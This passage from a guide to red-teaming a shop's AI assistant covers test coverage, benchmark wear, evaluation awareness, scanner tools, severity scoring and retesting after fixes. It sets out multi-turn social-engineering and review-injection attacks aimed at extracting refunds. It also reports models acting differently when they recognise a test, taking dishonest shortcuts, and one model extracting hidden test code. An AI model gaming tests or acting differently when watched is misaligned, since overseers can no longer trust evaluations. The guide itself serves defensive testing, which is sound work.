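Even then, each cell would have only five different prompts. If none causes a failure, the team can be 95% confident only that the failure rate for similar prompts is below about 45%. Testing every cell equally is expensive and still gives weak evidence about each one.

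The shop can instead set the depth of testing by risk. Each entry below covers six cells, one for each combination of language and conversation length.

| Risk | Chat window | Product review | Policy document | Order record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refund | Full | Reduced | Spot check | Reduced |
| Leaked address | Full | Reduced | Excluded | Reduced |
| Misstated policy | Reduced | Spot check | Full | Spot check |
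| Malicious link | Spot check | Full | Excluded | Excluded |
| Abusive reply | Reduced | Spot check | Excluded | Excluded |
| Valid request refused | Full | Spot check | Reduced | Spot check |

- Full means all six cells, with five prompts in each and ten attempts per prompt, or 300 runs.
- Reduced means all six cells, with three prompts in each and three attempts per prompt, or 54 runs.
- A spot check means two of the six cells, drawn at random, with three prompts and three attempts, or 18 runs.
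- Excluded means no runs and a written reason. Only a dishonest employee could plant an attack in a policy document, and the shop has left insiders out of scope. A link or insult in an order record would reach only the customer who typed it.

The plan needs 2,004 runs and 318 prompts. Reading the results would take about 33 hours instead of 120. Testing depth mostly follows the threat model, with two adjustments. Malicious links in reviews get full testing despite a middling score, because one review can reach many customers. Misstated policies drawn from policy documents also get full testing, because nearly all the earlier wrong answers came from an old policy document.

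Testers should draw the spot checks at random, since people tend to pick English and single messages when they choose for themselves. If the next two exercises draw from the cells not yet used, three exercises will cover all six cells. A failure in a spot check should move the whole entry up to full testing. The report should list the 28 cells the draw missed and the 30 excluded cells as untested. It shouldn't give one success rate for the whole table, because the heavily tested cells would dominate it.

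Translation can also make coverage look better than it is. If testers write 106 prompts in English and translate them into Spanish and Turkish, they have 318 prompts but only 106 ideas. Fluent speakers should write at least some of the Spanish and Turkish prompts from scratch.

### How a test wears out

Tests start to lose value once they are published, because developers can read them and their text can end up in training data. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was concerned that the model's exposure to old flaws might have affected the results, so it built another version from flaws of the previous three months. This solves the problem only temporarily, since those flaws will also become old.

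Some developers deliberately train on test prompts. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025), for example, draws on AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench to train its own defence. This is a reasonable way to teach a model to refuse, but the same prompts can't then show how the model handles requests it hasn't seen. A team's own prompts also become less useful as tests once engineers have fixed the failures they exposed.

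Duplicates accumulate in a prompt bank as testers add variants. The variants are worth keeping, since one may fail where another passes, but after each exercise someone should group those that share an idea. Software can suggest the groups by measuring how similar the prompts are. The team can then count each group once when it judges coverage.

### When the model recognises the test

Even a prompt that has never been published or used in training can produce misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario it has been given.

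The problem has grown since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, while scoring about the same on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the similar scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The worry is reasonable, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

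Recognising a test does no damage if the model behaves the same way regardless. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) applies this distinction between awareness and its effect to Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal signals during automated audits and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was, or whether the model behaved better or worse.

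*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on how telling a model it is being tested changes its behavior. Given a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It used only one task, and models are seldom told so plainly that they are being tested.

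Any team testing an agent can copy the method by running a sample of prompts twice, with and without such a line. If failures drop sharply, the test results are a poor predictor of what the agent will do when it believes the situation is real. If they don't, the results may still be a poor predictor, because the agent may have recognised the test both times.

Testers can also remove obvious clues that a scenario is a test, such as a customer called Test User 1, a single order for exactly $100 or a payment service labelled "sandbox". Prompts adapted from real conversations help, as does checking a sample of live conversations after launch. OpenAI added a general warning to the GPT-6 Astra system card a few days after publication, explaining in the change log that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

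### Publishing prompts or holding them back

Published benchmarks are useful even though they age, because other people can repeat the tests and find mistakes in them. The participant who removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench could do so only because HarmBench was open. Published benchmarks also give a starting point to teams that can't afford specialists.

Private prompts stay useful for longer, and keeping them private avoids giving attackers a list of methods, which is why MLCommons withholds the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark. However, outsiders have to trust whoever keeps the prompts. Good private material can also be scarce. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which models predict the outcomes of biology experiments. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model is unlikely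 to have seen the answers, but 21 questions are too few to distinguish two models unless their performance differs widely.

A model may be able to find test material that is hidden from the public. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Anyone testing an agent should therefore store private prompts, answers and scoring code on a computer that the agent can't reach. Even a chatbot test sends the prompts to the company that hosts the model, so the team should check whether that company may keep them or train on them.

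Most organisations should publish some of their test material and keep the rest private. They can publish the fields, the scoring rule and part of the prompt bank. If they write 200 prompts and choose at random which 100 to publish, they can also measure how quickly the public prompts become less useful as a test. Suppose a later model responds safely to 95 of the public prompts and only 80 of the private ones. The 15-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 24 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model, or someone adjusting it, has probably learned from the public prompts. The team should then rely on the private score, use the public prompts only for routine checks and write new ones.

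## Tools and evaluation frameworks

The shop's coverage plan includes 2,004 test runs, about half of them long conversations. Holding a thousand conversations by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours, more than the two testers have for the whole exercise. Software can send the messages and record the replies, but someone still has to read the results.

### Three things called frameworks

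An evaluation framework is software that runs tests against a target system, scores the results and records them. People also use "framework" for two other things. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a document about how an organisation should handle risk, and it might prompt a shop to decide who is responsible for a bad refund. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, which gives testers standard names for the attacks they tried.

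*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) uses "framework" for the NIST risk document, the MITRE attack catalogue and test software. The paper's software also tags each finding with NIST and MITRE entries, based on the type of goal and attack. A tag shows which topic a test touched, but not whether an organisation follows NIST's advice, much of which concerns responsibilities and decisions that no scanner can check. A guide should therefore write "risk document", "attack catalogue" or "test software" wherever a reader might confuse them.

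### One test, part by part

A scanner automatically sends a large set of attacks and reports which ones worked. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) reports the same basic design in four scanners, where one part produces prompts, the target replies, and another part judges the reply. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also describes a red-teaming system as a set of components. Each tool uses its own terms, so dividing the work into six parts makes the tools easier to compare. The table shows the terms used in the open-source tools PyRIT (Microsoft), garak (NVIDIA) and Inspect (the UK's AI Security Institute).

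| Part | PyRIT | garak | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the target | Target | Generator | Model provider |
| Source of prompts | Dataset | Probe | Dataset |
| Transformation of prompts | Converter | Usually part of the probe | Solver |
| Conversation control | Attack | Usually part of the probe | Solver or agent |
| Scoring | Scorer | Detector | Scorer |
| Logging and reporting | Memory | Report | Log |

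The shop's most worrying attack is a false story told over a dozen messages to get a forbidden refund. To test it, the software should first log in to the test copy as a made-up customer and use the chat window. Connecting straight to the rented model would be easier but would bypass the system prompt, the policy documents and the refund service.

Testing an injection hidden in a product review takes two connections, one to post the review and one to ask a model about the product. PyRIT allows for this. According to Microsoft's documentation, it can send a prompt to a file store that a model reads later.

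The prompt bank supplies the goal, such as a refund on a kettle bought too long ago. A transformation then changes the form of the request, for instance by translating it into Turkish or putting the text in an image. Testers can apply several transformations to the same request. A fluent speaker should check a sample of the translations, because a garbled request can fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant's defences.

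Conversation control matters when an attack takes more than one message. A second model usually plays the customer, reading each reply and writing the next message until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, according to Brokman and colleagues, the judge also decides whether to continue, so a scoring error can change how the test proceeds. Suppose the assistant announces a refund on the fourth message but never issues it. A judge that reads only the text may score this as a success and end the conversation before the software sends later messages that might have produced a real refund.

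The shop can avoid this by having the scorer check the payment records. Most tools let a team write its own scorer, but somebody has to write the few lines of code that fetch the records.

Finally, the software logs every attempt and reports a success rate calculated from the verdicts. Engineers fixing the problem need the conversations more than the rate, so a tool that can't export its logs is a poor choice, even if it has an attractive dashboard.

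### Four open-source tools

Of the four tools that follow, garak is the closest to an ordinary security scanner. NVIDIA says on its *garak* page that the company and outside contributors both update it. According to NVIDIA's instructions, garak by default runs every active probe (a group of related attacks) with the detectors recommended for that probe. This makes it convenient for a first look at an unfamiliar model. Its standard probes don't cover the shop's refund policy, and its default scoring has serious problems, described in the comparisons below.

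PyRIT is more of a toolkit for building your own tests. Microsoft's AI red team maintains it with outside contributors, and the red-teaming agent in Microsoft's Foundry platform is built on it. The current version, 1.2.1, includes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python library, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT* page. It can test a complete application over the web or by operating a browser, which suits the shop.

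The drawback of a kit is that testers have to know which parts to use. Dheekonda, who also co-wrote Microsoft's 2024 paper on PyRIT, and the other two researchers complain that people must learn which attacks suit a target and how to combine the converters. They also say that PyRIT, garak and promptfoo require users to write code, configure parameters and interpret output files. PyRIT's scanner and graphical interface now remove some of the coding, but testers still have to choose which attacks and converters to use.

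Developers describe their tests in a configuration file, and promptfoo generates attacks and grades the replies. The file makes the tests easy to rerun after each change to a product. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo announced that they had agreed to sell the company and promised that promptfoo would remain open source and continue to support models from many developers. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that do office work.

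The sale gives promptfoo more resources, but it also gives OpenAI control of a tool that tests both its own models and its competitors'. Nothing in the announcements suggests that OpenAI will favour its own models. A team that uses promptfoo to choose between suppliers should still check the scoring rules after each update, which it can do as long as the code is open.

Inspect has a wider purpose and comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute develops it with Meridian Labs, whose founder, JJ Allaire, created it. According to the institute, METR has built its own evaluation platform on Inspect. It can run an agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with limits on messages, time and cost, which makes it a strong choice for testing what an agent does over many steps.

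Many of the evaluations in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* measure abilities such as coding and reasoning, so a red team may have to supply its own attacks. According to its documentation, when a model grades the answers, the model under test does the grading unless the user names another. A beginner who overlooks this default could end up relying on a model they had just jailbroken to detect the jailbreak. Naming a different grader requires one extra setting.

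### What happened when researchers compared scanners

In late 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran four scanners, garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, against the same four models. They used about 5,000 prompts and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the scanners' classifications.

Garak had the widest variety of attacks. Its reported success rates ranged from about 20% for some kinds of attack to nearly 70% for attempts to get insecure code, but its error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37%. PyRIT, which used language models as judges, had the fewest scoring errors but no formal report format. Giskard produced a readable web page explaining each verdict and could adapt its attacks to a description of the product. CyberSecEval specialised in insecure code.

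All four tools have changed since then, so this ranking is not a sound basis for choosing one today. The attacks are also hard to compare because each scanner used its own prompts and its own judge, and Brokman and colleagues measured attack quality by the success rates those judges reported. A scanner whose judge often counted failed attacks as successes could therefore appear to have better attacks.

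*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of judge changes garak's results. The study ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models, collected about 23,000 replies, and scored the same replies twice, once with garak's default detectors and once with a language model, Grok-4.1. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In one category, which tests whether a model goes along with false claims, they disagreed on 97%.

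Another model, GPT-5.2, checked the replies in those 22 categories to determine which was right. Its verdicts matched those of garak's detectors 72% of the time and Grok's 89%. About 82% of garak's built-in evaluators follow fixed rules, such as looking for certain words, which explains many of the errors. On requests for malware, the default detector matched GPT-5.2's verdict only 21% of the time, compared with 95% for Grok.

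Fixed rules did better in four categories. One category tests whether a model repeats text from its training data, and a simple comparison with the original text is hard to beat there. The best results therefore came from replacing only some detectors. Replacing the few detectors that improved most raised accuracy from 72% to 82% and added 15 cents to a scan that cost about $15. Further replacements raised accuracy to nearly 89% for $1.66. Replacing every detector with Grok cost $5.25 and was slightly less accurate than the best mixture.

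These accuracy figures measure agreement with another model, so they should be read with some caution. One researcher labelled 200 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, but nobody else checked. The team also used the same replies to choose which detectors to replace and to measure the improvement, so the best mixture may do slightly worse on new data. These problems are too small to explain the large gaps. A team using any scanner should at least try a second judge on the same replies, which costs little and doesn't require running the attacks again.

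Neither study included promptfoo or Inspect. Researchers at Fujitsu, which develops its own scanner, wrote both studies. Independent teams could usefully repeat the work with current versions of the tools.

### OWASP's tool table

The tool appendix in OWASP's 2025 guide has 30 entries. Each has a description and a link, and all but two have a note on licensing. OWASP based the appendix on the experience of practitioners and the guide's contributors, and invited organisations to propose their own tools for the next version. It also warned that software from a public repository can itself introduce risk.

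The list mistakenly includes one tool twice, as Prompt Fuzzer and ps-fuzz. The two entries have slightly different descriptions but link to the same repository, so the list contains at most 29 projects.

A bigger problem for beginners is that the table mixes tools for very different jobs. CleverHans, Foolbox, Advertorch and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox come from an older line of machine-learning research, in which a typical attack makes tiny changes to a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. These tools could be useful if the shop used AI to inspect photos of damaged goods, but they won't help anyone test a chat about refunds. Gymnasium is for training and comparing reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, not for attacking them. Modelscan looks for malicious code inside model files, so it is useful to a company that downloads models but of little use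 to one that rents them.

The table lists its entries alphabetically, so ASCII Smuggler, which hides text inside prompts, sits next to a framework for defending image classifiers. Grouping the entries by the six parts of a test, or by what they attack, would have been more useful and taken little extra work. The table also doesn't show when each entry was last checked.

OWASP warns that DeepEval's red-team component depended on an online service run by promptfoo and might stop working without notice. It also notes that another project publishes its code without an open-source licence. Few readers would discover these problems themselves before building a test around the tool.

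The table's entries have quickly become outdated. PyRIT has moved from the address listed there, according to a notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)*. Promptfoo's founders agreed to sell to OpenAI. According to OWASP (2026), Zscaler has bought SPLX, and SentinelOne has bought Prompt Security, whose tool appears twice in the table.

### The landscape, the vendor criteria and the sponsors

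OWASP now covers tool selection in two documents outside the guide. Its *Red Teaming* page lists a "solutions landscape" for the second quarter of 2026, which maps products, and a separate set of criteria for judging vendors. A buyer can use the landscape to find candidates and the criteria to rule out most of them. The criteria should stay useful longer than the landscape, since what a good test requires doesn't depend on who owns a company.

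Many buyers can't tell whether a vendor can test a real system or only run a packaged set of jailbreaks, as Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) explains. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* lists good and bad signs to help buyers judge. It classifies chatbots and systems that retrieve documents as "simple", and agents that call tools as "advanced". The shop's assistant retrieves documents and issues refunds, so a vendor would have to meet both sets of requirements.

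According to Help Net Security, a good vendor can reproduce a long conversation, writes tests for the particular product, and has a person verify the most serious findings. Bad signs include a stock jailbreak library sold as original work, a promise of complete coverage, and a severity score that the vendor can't explain. For advanced systems, the vendor should test the system's actions as well as its text. Help Net Security's criteria also cover where customers' prompts go, how long the vendor keeps them, and whether another company's model receives them.

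Most of these questions are sensible, and a small company could put them to a salesperson in an hour. But the answers are only claims, so a buyer learns more by asking the vendor to attack a test copy that contains a few known weaknesses.

Companies that sell AI security products help fund this work. OWASP said in the 2025 guide that it remains neutral and that sponsors get public recognition but no special say in how the project is run. Dreadnode and Prompt Security, whose products compete in this market, were among that guide's supporters. The sponsors OWASP welcomed in March 2026 included Fujitsu and NeuralTrust, which contributed to the 2026 manual. In the announcement, a Fujitsu executive said the company uses OWASP's material to develop its scanner and contributes to OWASP's guidelines.

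None of this shows that a sponsor influenced an entry. People who build these tools know them well, and a guide written without their help would probably be worse. But governance rules don't remove every source of bias. A vendor that helps write buying criteria may honestly believe that the most important tests are the ones its product does well. The 2025 guide also lists contributors without their employers. One is Ian Webster, which is also the name of promptfoo's co-founder, and readers of the tool table would want to know whether they are the same person.

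OWASP could deal with most of this by publishing the rule for including a product, the date of the last check, and the employer of everyone who worked on the list. It could also mark each sponsor's products. Readers could then judge for themselves, and the project wouldn't have to give up the money or the expertise.

### An agent that sets up the tests

A May 2026 paper by Dheekonda and colleagues at Dreadnode presents the company's AI agent, which is meant to spare testers from complicated tools. A tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses an attack, writes a Python script, runs it and summarises the results. The tester can reply with a request such as "try a longer conversation", and the agent keeps the same target and goal. The agent can draw on more than 45 attack methods, 450 transformations and 130 scorers, and testers can inspect and rerun its scripts.

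In the paper's case study, an agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout, a model whose weights anyone can download. It used 68 goals involving harmful content or bias, three attack methods and five options for transforming the prompts, one of which left them unchanged. The agent ran 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and the human operator wrote no code.

The paper's counts support a lower success rate than the 85% it reports. Of the 674 attacks, 401 were full jailbreaks, 20 were partial jailbreaks and 253 were refused, so 421, or 62%, succeeded at least partly. The 85% apparently comes from dividing 573 "findings" by the 674 attacks. Of those findings, 152 have low severity and the other 421 match the number of full and partial jailbreaks, so the low-severity findings seem to be refusals. The paper also reports success rates of 100%, 100% and 96% for the three attack methods,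 which can't average out to 85%, so it must have used more than one way of counting.

The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. A different judge or a sample of human labels would make even the 62% figure easier to trust.

Dheekonda and colleagues measured the three hours behind "From Weeks to Hours" in their title, but not the weeks. They didn't time anyone doing the same job with PyRIT or another library, and they acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choices with an expert's. Their estimate that a full assessment would take days is based on their company's own experience. Much of the speed comes from automation in general, since an ordinary script could also send 43 prompts a minute. The agent might instead save the time people spend writing and repairing that script.

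This saving is plausible, and probably large for a team with no programmer. Agents in late 2026 also write code considerably better than those of a year earlier. A fair test would give two groups the same product and goals, let only one use the agent, and time both from the first instruction to a report that people had checked.

Checking the findings could easily take longer than running the attacks. One person would need about 48 hours to read 573 findings at five minutes each. Dheekonda and colleagues recognise that automated judges can mistake a partial answer with safety warnings for a full jailbreak. Their software lets people correct a verdict and then recalculates the totals, but the case study doesn't report how many findings anyone checked or changed.

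People also have to set the severity. Dreadnode's software calculates it from the type of goal and the judge's score, but a formula like this can't account for whether the shop could undo the damage. Someone also has to check what the agent left out. It may pick three attacks that work well on chatbots and never post a product review, and its summary wouldn't show the omission.

The case study tested a model alone, with no refund service or policy documents. If a team tries such an agent on a product, all the containment rules for attacking agents apply, because the agent writes and runs its own code.

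### Choosing a tool for the shop

A team's choice of tools limits what it can find. CSET's *AI red teaming design threat models and tools* compares this to testing a bank's security. Lockpicks are essential for testing the doors, but a tester who hopes to talk past the staff would look suspicious carrying them. A team should therefore define its threat model before choosing tools. A guide can state the criteria below without naming products, and they apply equally to free software, paid services and scripts the team writes itself.

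| What to require | What this means for the shop |
|---|---|
| Reaches the product by the routes an attacker would use | Logs in as a made-up customer, posts a review and sends requests to the refund service |
| Controls whole conversations and starts each one fresh | Tells a false story over a dozen messages, with nothing left over from the last attempt |
| Accepts the team's own goals, prompts and languages | Uses the shop's prompt bank in English, Spanish and Turkish |
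| Lets the team replace the scorer | Counts a refund only when the payment records show one |
| Exports every attempt, including failures | Saves messages, refunds, versions, settings and verdicts in a format that other software can read |
| Keeps data where the team wants it | Sends no real customer's messages to the tool's maker or to another model company |
| Has limits and a way to stop | Ends the run at a set cost and lets either tester halt it |
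| Has an active maintainer and a usable licence | Has had a release in the past six months, and the shop can keep the current version if the owner changes |
| Finds weaknesses that the team already knows about | Passes a trial on a deliberately weakened copy |

The last requirement is the most informative. The shop can restore the old returns policy in its test copy and remove the daily refund limit. If a tool finds neither problem in a day, a long list of attack methods shouldn't count in its favor. The testers should then run the tool on the repaired copy, since any report of the same failures there is a false alarm.

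No general scanner is likely to meet all nine requirements without some work. The shop's engineers would have to write code that connects the scanner to the chat window and checks the payment records, which might take a day or two. That work is clearly worthwhile for 2,004 runs, repeated after important changes, though it would hardly have been for the original 20 long conversations.

The shop could sensibly spend one afternoon running a ready-made scanner against the whole assistant, mainly to catch well-known attacks that its filters ought to stop. It can then use a toolkit with replaceable parts to test refunds and hidden instructions. Its testers should still hold the first few conversations themselves, because they don't yet know which false claims the assistant will accept. They also need to set aside the 33 hours of reading that the coverage plan requires. If the budget is too small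 for that, the shop should cut the number of runs before the reading.

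## Reporting findings and retesting after a fix

A finding has to contain enough detail for someone else to reproduce the failure, including how many attempts that may take. An engineer who tries the testers' refund attack only once will probably see the shop's assistant refuse, and may conclude that the problem has gone away.

### What goes into a finding

In its 2025 guide, OWASP asks that each finding include the test case, the evidence, an impact assessment and specific recommendations for repair. Because a generative system's answers vary, the record also needs the exact version and settings, the number of attempts and the rule for success. Here is a complete finding for the refunds, with invented details.

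| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number, date and title | F-01, 9 November 2026: assistant pays forbidden refunds after a customer builds up a false story |
| System | Assistant version 14 on the test copy, with the live product's prompts, tools, filters and permissions; policy documents of 2 November; the AI company's name and release number for the model |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, with a new conversation for each attempt |
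| Tester's access | One customer account and no inside knowledge |
| Attack | Chat window, in English, about 12 messages. The tester falsely claims that an employee has approved an exception and adds details when the assistant hesitates |
| Expected behaviour | Declines, explains the policy and offers to pass the claim to an employee |
| Success rule | The payment records show a refund that the policy forbids |
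| Result | 4 successes in 20 conversations (95% interval: 8% to 42%). All 50 single-message attempts failed |
| Evidence | All 20 full conversations, the documents the assistant retrieved, its requests to the refund service and the payment records. Only the testers and the engineers making the repair have access |
| Effect | Up to $100 per refund, for about 50 minutes of a fraudster's time |
| Severity | High |
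| Likely cause | The refund service checks the amount but not whether the customer qualifies |
| Recommendation | Make the refund service check the purchase date and any exception |
| Owner and deadline | Lead payments engineer, 23 November |
| Closing test | No forbidden refunds in 107 new conversations, and no clear rise in refusals of valid requests |

The evidence includes the 16 failed conversations because engineers can learn from what went differently in them. It should also include the tester's plan for responding to the assistant, because a transcript alone isn't enough to repeat a long attack. The assistant's third reply may differ next time, and the tester's fourth message may then no longer make sense.

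If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, an engineer needs 14 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the true rate is 8%, the engineer needs 36. The AI company may also change the model without renaming it, so the saved evidence has to be convincing even if nobody can reproduce the attack later. "Could not reproduce" should be a separate status from "fixed".

### Rating severity

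OWASP suggests four severity levels, which organisations can adapt:

- Critical: an immediate safety or security risk that needs immediate attention.
- High: a significant ethical or operational impact that needs a rapid response.
- Medium: a notable concern that needs a planned repair.
- Low: a minor issue to track and consider later.

Suppose a later test gets the assistant to reveal another customer's address in 1 of 2,000 attempts. A "critical" rating seems right, because a violent former partner could use the address and the shop can't undo the disclosure. The failure's rarity is a weak reason to say the risk isn't immediate, since a program could make another 2,000 attempts and, at the same rate, would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

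Now suppose the assistant tells 30% of customers receiving refunds that the money will arrive in three days, when it takes five. One such mistake is "Low". But if the shop pays 400 refunds a day, the assistant misleads 120 people daily. If a quarter of them phone the shop for six minutes each, staff lose three hours a day, which could count as a significant operational impact and therefore "High".

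OWASP's levels can't settle either dispute because they don't account for frequency. They also mix the type of harm with its size. Under a literal reading, only safety and security problems can be Critical, so an assistant's wrongful refusal of every Turkish-speaking customer might never be rated above High.

A newer OWASP scheme, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), calculates severity with a formula. Its version 0.8 came out in March 2026, as Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced. OWASP starts with a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. It then adds points for features of the agent that could make the flaw more damaging:

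AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F ÷ 10 × T) × M

- F is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. They include acting without human approval, access to powerful tools, long-term memory and poor logs.
- T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
- M is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

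Scores of 9 or more are Critical, 7 to 8.9 High, 4 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

The shop's assistant has an F of about 4.5. It gets full points for paying refunds on its own and for using tools based on ordinary-language input, half points for five other factors and none for the rest. If the address leak has a CVSS score of 7.1, its AIVSS score is 7.1 + 2.9 × 0.45 × 0.97, or 8.4 (High). The wrong refund date isn't a security flaw, so CVSS doesn't apply to it. If the shop entered zero anyway, the formula would return 4.4 (Medium), as it would for any harmless quirk of this assistant.

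AIVSS can also make it harder to decide what to fix first because it rates more flaws as Critical. In the document's first eight worked examples, it rates seven flaws as Critical, while CVSS alone rates three that way. Strong protections limit every AIVSS score to 6.7, so a team that overrates its protections can turn any Critical finding into a Medium one. OWASP tries to prevent this by assuming protections are weak unless the team has validated them, and it calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional. Neither the formula nor the four levels account for how often an attack succeeds.

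The scheme is still useful for making a team consider what its agent can do. OWASP also sensibly advises against averaging scores or treating 9.7 as meaningfully worse than 9.4. The four levels are enough for a small shop if it separately records, for each finding, how much harm one failure causes, how often the failure happens, how many people it could affect and whether the shop can reverse the harm. A grave, irreversible harm should rate at least High, however rare it is.

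### From root cause to closed finding

The engineers compare the four conversations that ended in a refund with the sixteen that didn't. In all four, the assistant told the refund service that an employee had approved an exception. No employee had, and the service issued the refunds without checking. That missing check was the root cause of the failure, though the false story triggered it.

Several repairs would block the recorded attack. The engineers could quickly add an instruction to the system prompt to distrust claims of approval, but an attacker might still succeed with a different story. Having an employee review every refund would be safer but would remove much of the assistant's value. The daily cap the engineers have already added limits the losses but doesn't stop the attack.

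They decide to make the refund service compare the purchase date with the policy and pay for an exception only if an employee has logged it. A customer can still fool the model, but that no longer produces a refund. This follows OWASP's advice to restrict an agent's tools, memory or independence, or to add human oversight, when the agent's powers contribute more to the AIVSS score than the underlying flaw does. Those powers can raise a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 to an AIVSS score of 7.1.

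OWASP tells teams to retest after each fix and warns that results with generative AI "aren't simply pass/fail". Repeating the original 20 conversations would be too small a test.

The testers therefore write 107 new conversations, the number needed to meet the owner's limit on losses. These vary the story, the language, the product and how the customer got it, and a tester who knows how the new check works writes half of them. The testers also run them against the old version, because attacks that fail against both versions are no evidence that the fix worked.

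The old version pays 19 forbidden refunds and the new version pays 3. Those three refunds are all for gifts, which have no order in the customer's account, so the refund service relies on the date the customer gives. The engineers change the service to require the giver's order number. Because the engineers have now seen the earlier conversations, the testers write another 107 and get no forbidden refunds.

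After the fix, the assistant also wrongly refuses more valid requests from honest customers, 14 out of 200 compared with 3 before. Most of the additional refusals involve exceptions that employees had promised by email but never logged. Once employees start logging them, wrongful refusals fall to 4, and chance could explain the difference from the original 3.

Two automated tests now run before each release. One sends a forbidden request directly to the refund service, which follows fixed rules, so a single attempt is enough. The other runs 20 conversations with the whole assistant, using attacks that worked on the old version. Any forbidden refund blocks the release. If the failure rate returned to 20%, the conversation test would detect it about 99% of the time, but it would detect a 2% rate only a third of the time. The shop still needs a full retest after major changes.

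Someone other than the engineer who made the fix should close the finding. If the organization decides not to fix a weakness, the record should include the name of the person who accepted the risk and a date for reviewing the decision.

### Why more failures need not mean more danger

A company that publishes its results may look worse because it tested more thoroughly. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation, explains that a rise in harmful outputs may mean that a company ran more tests, added new types of attack or got better at detecting failures. The guide also points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts (50%) mean something very different from 500 in 10 million (0.005%).

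Better detection can have a similar effect. Suppose a company finds 200 harmful outputs in 10,000 attempts one year, using a detector that catches half of them. The next year it finds 500 in 50,000 attempts, with a detector that catches 90%. The published count more than doubles, but the estimated failure rate falls from 4% to about 1.1%, assuming neither detector raises false alarms.

Even these rates are comparable only if the attacks were similar. The Tech Coalition wants companies to publish what they tested, how and why they tested it, what they changed in response, and any major changes in method since the last report. Missing context limits what readers can conclude from the results.

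This argument suits the companies in the alliance because it explains their bad numbers. But the arithmetic is right, and the Coalition's worry that a focus on totals will discourage thorough testing is reasonable. A company can make its explanation easier to check by rerunning some of last year's tests with last year's detector and reporting those results separately.

### Who needs to know what

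| Reader | What to tell them | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Possible losses, open findings, untested areas and decisions they need to make | Full attack transcripts, unless a decision depends on them |
| Engineers | The complete finding and its evidence | Real customers' data that the repair doesn't require |
| The company that supplies the model | Evidence of any weakness in the model itself | The shop's unrelated data and passwords |
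| Regulators | Whatever the law requires, including methods, results and limitations | Nothing they are entitled to see, though the shop should mark trade secrets |
| The public | Versions and risks tested, types of attack, number of attempts, results, repairs and known gaps | Working attacks, details that would help someone exploit an open flaw, and private data |

Urgent findings shouldn't wait for the final report. OWASP says getting critical issues to senior management promptly may be the most important test of a mature red team. If the shop's testers find a repeatable address leak, they should phone the owner that day, and the owner should be ready to switch off the order search.

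Some details of an attack should stay private even after a fix, because the same attack may work on other companies' assistants. But the shop shouldn't hide a risk that customers could avoid. If the chat may expose card numbers, for example, the shop can warn customers not to type them there and still not explain how the attack works.

### Legal duties

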